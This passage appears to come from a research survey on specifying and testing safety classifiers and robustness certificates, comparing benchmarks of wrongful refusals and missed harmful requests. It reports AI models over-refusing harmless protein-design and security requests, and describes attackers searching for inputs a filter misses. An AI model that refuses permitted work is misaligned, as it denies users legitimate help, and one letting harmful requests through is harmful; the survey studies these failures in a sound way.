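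Liu and Chu also found that, in a model with 4 billion parameters, typing errors moved the representation further than replacing words with equivalents did. A reader corrects a typing error without thinking, but the error can split the word into pieces that are unfamiliar to the model. None of the 11 models they tested had more than 4 billion parameters, so the leading models may behave differently.

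Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, try to separate edits that keep the meaning from edits that change it by their direction, much as projected displacement does for images. They learn directions in a model's representation that can reconstruct the shifts caused by changes in meaning, but along which paraphrases cause as little movement as possible. Suppose a representation has two numbers, paraphrases change only the first, and changes in meaning affect only the second. The method would then learn the direction (0, 1). A paraphrase that moves the representation by (3, 0) causes no movement along that direction, while an inserted "not" that moves it by (0, 0.5) does, although the paraphrase moves the representation six times as far.

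The learned directions reportedly also work for styles of paraphrase left out of training. If this result holds up, a specification could allow large movements that keep the meaning and forbid a classifier from giving the same answer across small movements that change it. Learning the directions requires edits already labeled by whether they change the meaning, and the directions may be vulnerable to attack, as learned distances between images are.

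## Requirements for a safety classifier that must avoid both failures

Companies that offer language models often use a classifier to filter requests before they reach the model. The classifier either allows a request or blocks it because an answer could help someone do harm.

Suppose a filter allows a student to ask how to avoid failing a test. If it then blocks "How can I not bomb the test at school?" because of the word "bomb", it is oversensitive, since the question is still harmless. "How can I kill a Python process?" is also harmless, because it asks how to stop a program. Replacing "Python process" with "person" makes the question harmful, and a filter that still allows it is undersensitive. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024), a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones that resemble them, includes questions like these.

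Whether an error counts as oversensitivity or undersensitivity depends on the starting input. If the original question is about killing a person, a filter that still blocks it after "person" is changed to "Python process" is also undersensitive, although users experience an unjustified refusal. It is simpler to classify a filter's errors by their effect, as wrongful refusals that block harmless requests or misses that allow harmful ones.

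### A specification in three parts

A filter needs a specification with three parts, here with examples that start from the question about the Python process.

| Part | What the filter must do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer must hold | Give the original label | "How do I stop a Python process?" (allow) |
| The answer must change | Give a stated new label | "How can I kill a person?" (block) |
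| Open | Anything, or abstain | "How can I kill a process on my flatmate's computer?" |

The usual robustness requirement leaves the second part empty, so a filter that allows everything meets the requirement for every harmless original. The parts must also be consistent, so no request may have two different required labels.

Translations and rewordings belong in the first part. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) paired harmful prompts about national security with harmless ones on similar topics. Some models refused the harmless prompts up to about twice as often in Korean as in English. According to *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models that infer the same intent from two wordings may still respond to them differently.

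The second part resembles a contrast set and should include edits in both directions. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution. One asks for a factual explanation, and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade.

The specification needs its third part because qualified people disagree. In *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), three security experts rated, on a four-point scale, how much closer a demonstration of a software flaw would bring someone to a working attack. Two experts gave the same score in 52.5% of comparisons, and were on opposite sides of the line between safe and risky in 17.6%. Requiring a single label for every disputed request would count a filter as wrong for agreeing with a competent minority. However, any filter would pass a specification that left everything open, so whoever writes the specification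 should publish the size of each part.

### Wrongful refusals and misses in current systems

Some filters do well on XSTest. The filter in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flags 4.00% of the harmless prompts. The paper also reports an F1 score of 95.26%, which reflects both false alarms and missed harmful prompts. If that score covers all 450 prompts and treats harmful prompts as the positive class, the filter missed 9 of the 200 harmful prompts, or 4.5%.

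Most of the other measurements cover whole systems, in which the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, most of them small and fairly old. The correlation between wrongful refusals and misses was −0.03, so a model's rate of wrongful refusals barely predicts how often it helps with harmful requests.

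In *VSCBench*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about similar pictures, such as those of edible and poisonous mushrooms. They counted a warning as correct for a harmful picture and as an error for a harmless one.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set describe the same task and differ only in the target protein's risk category. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless requests, 54.0% of the borderline ones and 81.7% of those in the highest category. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, 96.2% and 100%. The previous version, Opus 4.6, refused only 33.3% of the harmless requests and already refused 100% in the highest category, so the newer version wrongly refused more requests without improving on that category.

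Even the highest-category requests have a legitimate research purpose, so it is not clear that a model should refuse them. Weidener and colleagues added 15 requests without such a purpose, which every model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96.0% of these but only 17.0% of the highest category. Gemini looks poor if the whole category counts as harmful, but nearly as good as Grok if only the 15 added requests do. Those 15 are worded differently from the harmless requests, which may make them easier to tell apart.

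For each of 430 software flaws, Saebo and colleagues asked models, in separate requests, for an explanation, a demonstration and a working attack. They counted all explanations as safe and all attacks as risky, and used the experts' scores to sort the demonstrations into safe and risky. Five of the seven closed-weight models refused every risky request, but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. These five refused every demonstration, including 157 that the experts considered low-risk.

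A fixed rule that allows every explanation and blocks everything else would allow 430 of the 587 safe requests and none of the 703 risky ones. None of the ten models beat this rule on the benchmark's combined score, even though the rule does not take the individual flaw into account. This result is especially relevant to filters, because 99.5% of the closed-weight models' refusals came from the providers' content filters or from a switch to another model.

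The table shows some of the most contrasting results. For Weidener and colleagues, the misses are on the 15 requests that every model should refuse.

| Source | System | Wrongful refusals | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
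| Geng and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.3% | 10.9% |
| Geng and colleagues | DeepSeek-VL | 3.8% | 73.1% |
| Weidener and colleagues | Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Weidener and colleagues | Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 98.7% |
| Saebo and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 0% |
| Saebo and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.4% | 0% |

Rows from different sources are not comparable, because they use different requests and different rules for what counts as a refusal. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), three AI judges read the same answers and found a warning or refusal in 26.2%, 36.8% and 48.8% of them. The paper also reports a test of a small model on requests whose safety depends on the accompanying picture. One person labelled the answers and found a warning or refusal for 66.7% of the safe scenes and 75.0% of the unsafe ones. With only 24 pairs, that difference could easily be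 chance, so there is little sign that the picture influenced the model's caution.

### Abstention and its price

Instead of labeling a request, a filter that can abstain might send it to a human reviewer or ask the user what they mean. In the one-dimensional example, where the true label changes at 0, suppose a classifier answers plus at or above 0.25, answers minus below −0.25, and abstains in between. It never gives a wrong label, and no perturbation of up to 0.5 can turn one label into the other, because the inputs it labels plus are more than 0.5 away from those it labels minus.

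Abstaining leaves inputs between −0.25 and 0.25 without an answer, although each has a definite label. An attacker can also force an abstention, for example by moving the input 0.3 to 0.2. This doesn't produce a wrong label, but it creates work for the reviewers. A hypothetical filter that receives a million requests a day and abstains on 1% of them would send 10,000 to reviewers. At two minutes each, that is about 333 hours of work a day, or 42 people working eight hours.

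A classifier can use certificates to decide when to abstain. For each input, it tries to prove that its answer is constant within a radius of 0.25, and it abstains if the proof fails. With a threshold at 0, this produces exactly the classifier above.

But the proof concerns the classifier's boundary, which may be in the wrong place. With its threshold at −0.3, the classifier would certify plus from −0.05 upwards. It would still mislabel inputs between −0.05 and 0, instead of all those between −0.3 and 0. It would also decline inputs between −0.55 and −0.3, which it previously labelled correctly.

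A classifier that always answers plus can certify every answer and never has to abstain. Undersensitivity therefore lowers the abstention rate, and a low rate is a good sign only if the classifier also changes its answer when the true class changes.

Language models already have a similar third output, because they can give a partial answer with warnings or redirect the request. In Weidener and colleagues' experiment, such responses made up about 23% of the responses that were not strict refusals for harmless requests, 25% for borderline requests and 23% for the highest-risk requests. The models as a group therefore hardly concentrated them on borderline requests, where they would be most useful.

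### Why one number is not enough

In a hypothetical example, people make 1,000 edits to harmless requests. Of these edits, 950 leave the request harmless and 50 make it harmful. Filter A wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless edited requests and misses 5% of the harmful ones. Filter B wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones and misses 40% of the harmful ones.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
| --- | --- | --- |
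| Wrongful refusals | 95 | 9.5 |
| Misses | 2.5 | 20 |
| Total cost if a miss costs as much as a wrongful refusal | 97.5 | 29.5 |
| Total cost if a miss costs ten times as much | 120 | 209.5 |

If a wrongful refusal costs 1 and a miss costs m, the two filters cost the same when

95 + 2.5m = 9.5 + 20m,

so m = 85.5/17.5, or about 4.9. Filter B is cheaper below this value and filter A above it.

Single scores hide this choice. Filter B has the higher accuracy, 97.1% against 90.3%, but filter A scores higher on the share of harm caught minus the wrongful refusal rate, 0.85 against 0.59. Saebo and colleagues use an equivalent score, on which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 are almost equal, at 0.555 and 0.554. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every risky request, while Opus 4.8 complied with more requests, both risky and safe. A company choosing between them would need to know both rates.

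The break-even point also depends on how common harmful edits are. If only 5 of the 1,000 edits make a request harmful, the break-even point rises from 4.9 to about 51. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends weighting failure rates by how often each kind of case occurs in use. Benchmarks with equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests leave out this weighting.

Which error is worse also depends on the application. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that blocking an important email is worse than letting spam through. For a filter against dangerous requests, missing one will often be worse than blocking a harmless request. Averaging errors over ordinary edits also understates the danger from an attacker, who looks for inputs the filter misses.

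When it is unclear how serious each kind of error is, one can set each filter's threshold so that all of them wrongly block the same share of harmless requests, then compare how much harm they catch. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) made this comparison and found that monitors that read a model's internal activations did no better than the model's own refusals.

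### Matching the tests to the training

Some training prompts in *Safety for Whom?* use alarming words in harmless settings, such as "attack" in the analysis of an election campaign. A filter trained only on such prompts could learn to ignore "attack" whenever a prompt mentions an election. A test for this needs harmful requests that use the same word in the same setting. A test that used only openly violent requests about other subjects could miss the problem, much as tests with weight edits missed the loss of sensitivity in the spanning-tree experiment.

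Training on both members of each pair might prevent the problem. In *Safety for Whom?*, adding boundary pairs to the training data sharply reduced wrongful refusals near the boundary, while the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed high. However, the direct evidence that the wrong test can hide a loss comes from graphs, where every label is certain, and filters may behave differently.

### What a certificate adds and leaves out

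Unlike tests, certificates cover inputs that only a future attack would find, and they can also be useful for edits that must change the answer. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) says that the standard format for verification programs specifies a range for each input value and a condition on the outputs. This format does not require the output to match an original image's label. For the handwritten 3 that became a 5, one could ask for a proof that the classifier outputs 5 throughout a small ball around the edited image.

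Research has concentrated on proving that a classifier's answer stays the same near a given input. Alberti and colleagues explain that this property is easy to state, while a full specification for images or text is often impractical. Even a proof of stability may not apply to the system in use. Programs often rescale an input before the network receives it, and the specification may omit this step. Most verification tools also express specifications in exact arithmetic, while networks round their numbers.

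A robustness certificate applies only to a network with the exact weights that were verified. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.057 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, a leading verification program certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the ten networks. For networks that classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost, this standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

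All the networks were tested on the same 100 images, so the choice of images can't explain these differences. But the study is small, and the MNIST radius is less than a fortieth of the usual 0.3. The program also had only five minutes per image, so some uncertified images may still be stable. Le and Cao compare the variation with the improvements of 2 to 10 points that 11 papers report without confidence intervals. The comparison is a good reason to ask for repeated training runs, but it doesn't show that those improvements are due to chance. Le and Cao describe only ordinary training, and networks trained to be certifiable may vary less.

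A company that retrains its filter therefore needs new certificates, even if the accuracy hasn't changed. Le and Cao object to training many networks and keeping the one with the most certificates, but their objection applies to claims about a training method. For a single filter, this selection seems acceptable if the company then certifies the chosen network on new inputs, since the proofs are about that network. The new inputs matter because, on MNIST, networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other half, but on Mars this was much less reliable.

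### Are small norm balls a necessary minimum?

According to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), small norm balls were originally used to keep perturbations imperceptible. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible and found no compelling example. Spammers write new messages instead of making small changes to old ones. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

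A digit classifier adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 fell to 0% accuracy under an attack that changed only background pixels at least a short distance from the strokes. Every attacked image still showed the same digit. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include these images would also contain images of other digits, so training at a larger radius would not have helped.

The best defence of norm balls is the argument in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that robustness within them is a minimum requirement for resisting realistic attacks. This argument works if the true label is constant within the ball and the attacker can make the perturbations in it.

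The second condition depends on what *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Someone who uploads a picture to a website controls every pixel value, so they can exploit an upload filter that fails at 1/255. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has much less control over the pixels a camera records. For text, a small ball in embedding space may contain no other sentence, so failing there may not matter.

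Meeting the minimum can also make a filter worse in other ways. Gilmer and colleagues note that many defences increase errors on unaltered inputs, which an attacker can exploit without perturbing anything. In one comparison they reproduce, a robust model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time, because it gained about 13 times as much accuracy under attack as it lost without one. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks security depends less on the number of errors than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, which would make a reliable weakness to tiny perturbations serious even if ordinary errors are rare.

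Goodfellow's point is a good reason to keep a minimum robustness requirement for a filter that receives uploaded pictures. The first part of the filter's specification should require robustness within a small norm ball, with a radius at which people's labels don't change. If a filter fails this requirement, that is a reason to reject it or to send the affected pictures to a reviewer. Passing is a weak reason to prefer one filter to another, because an attacker who can't succeed inside the ball can make a larger change.
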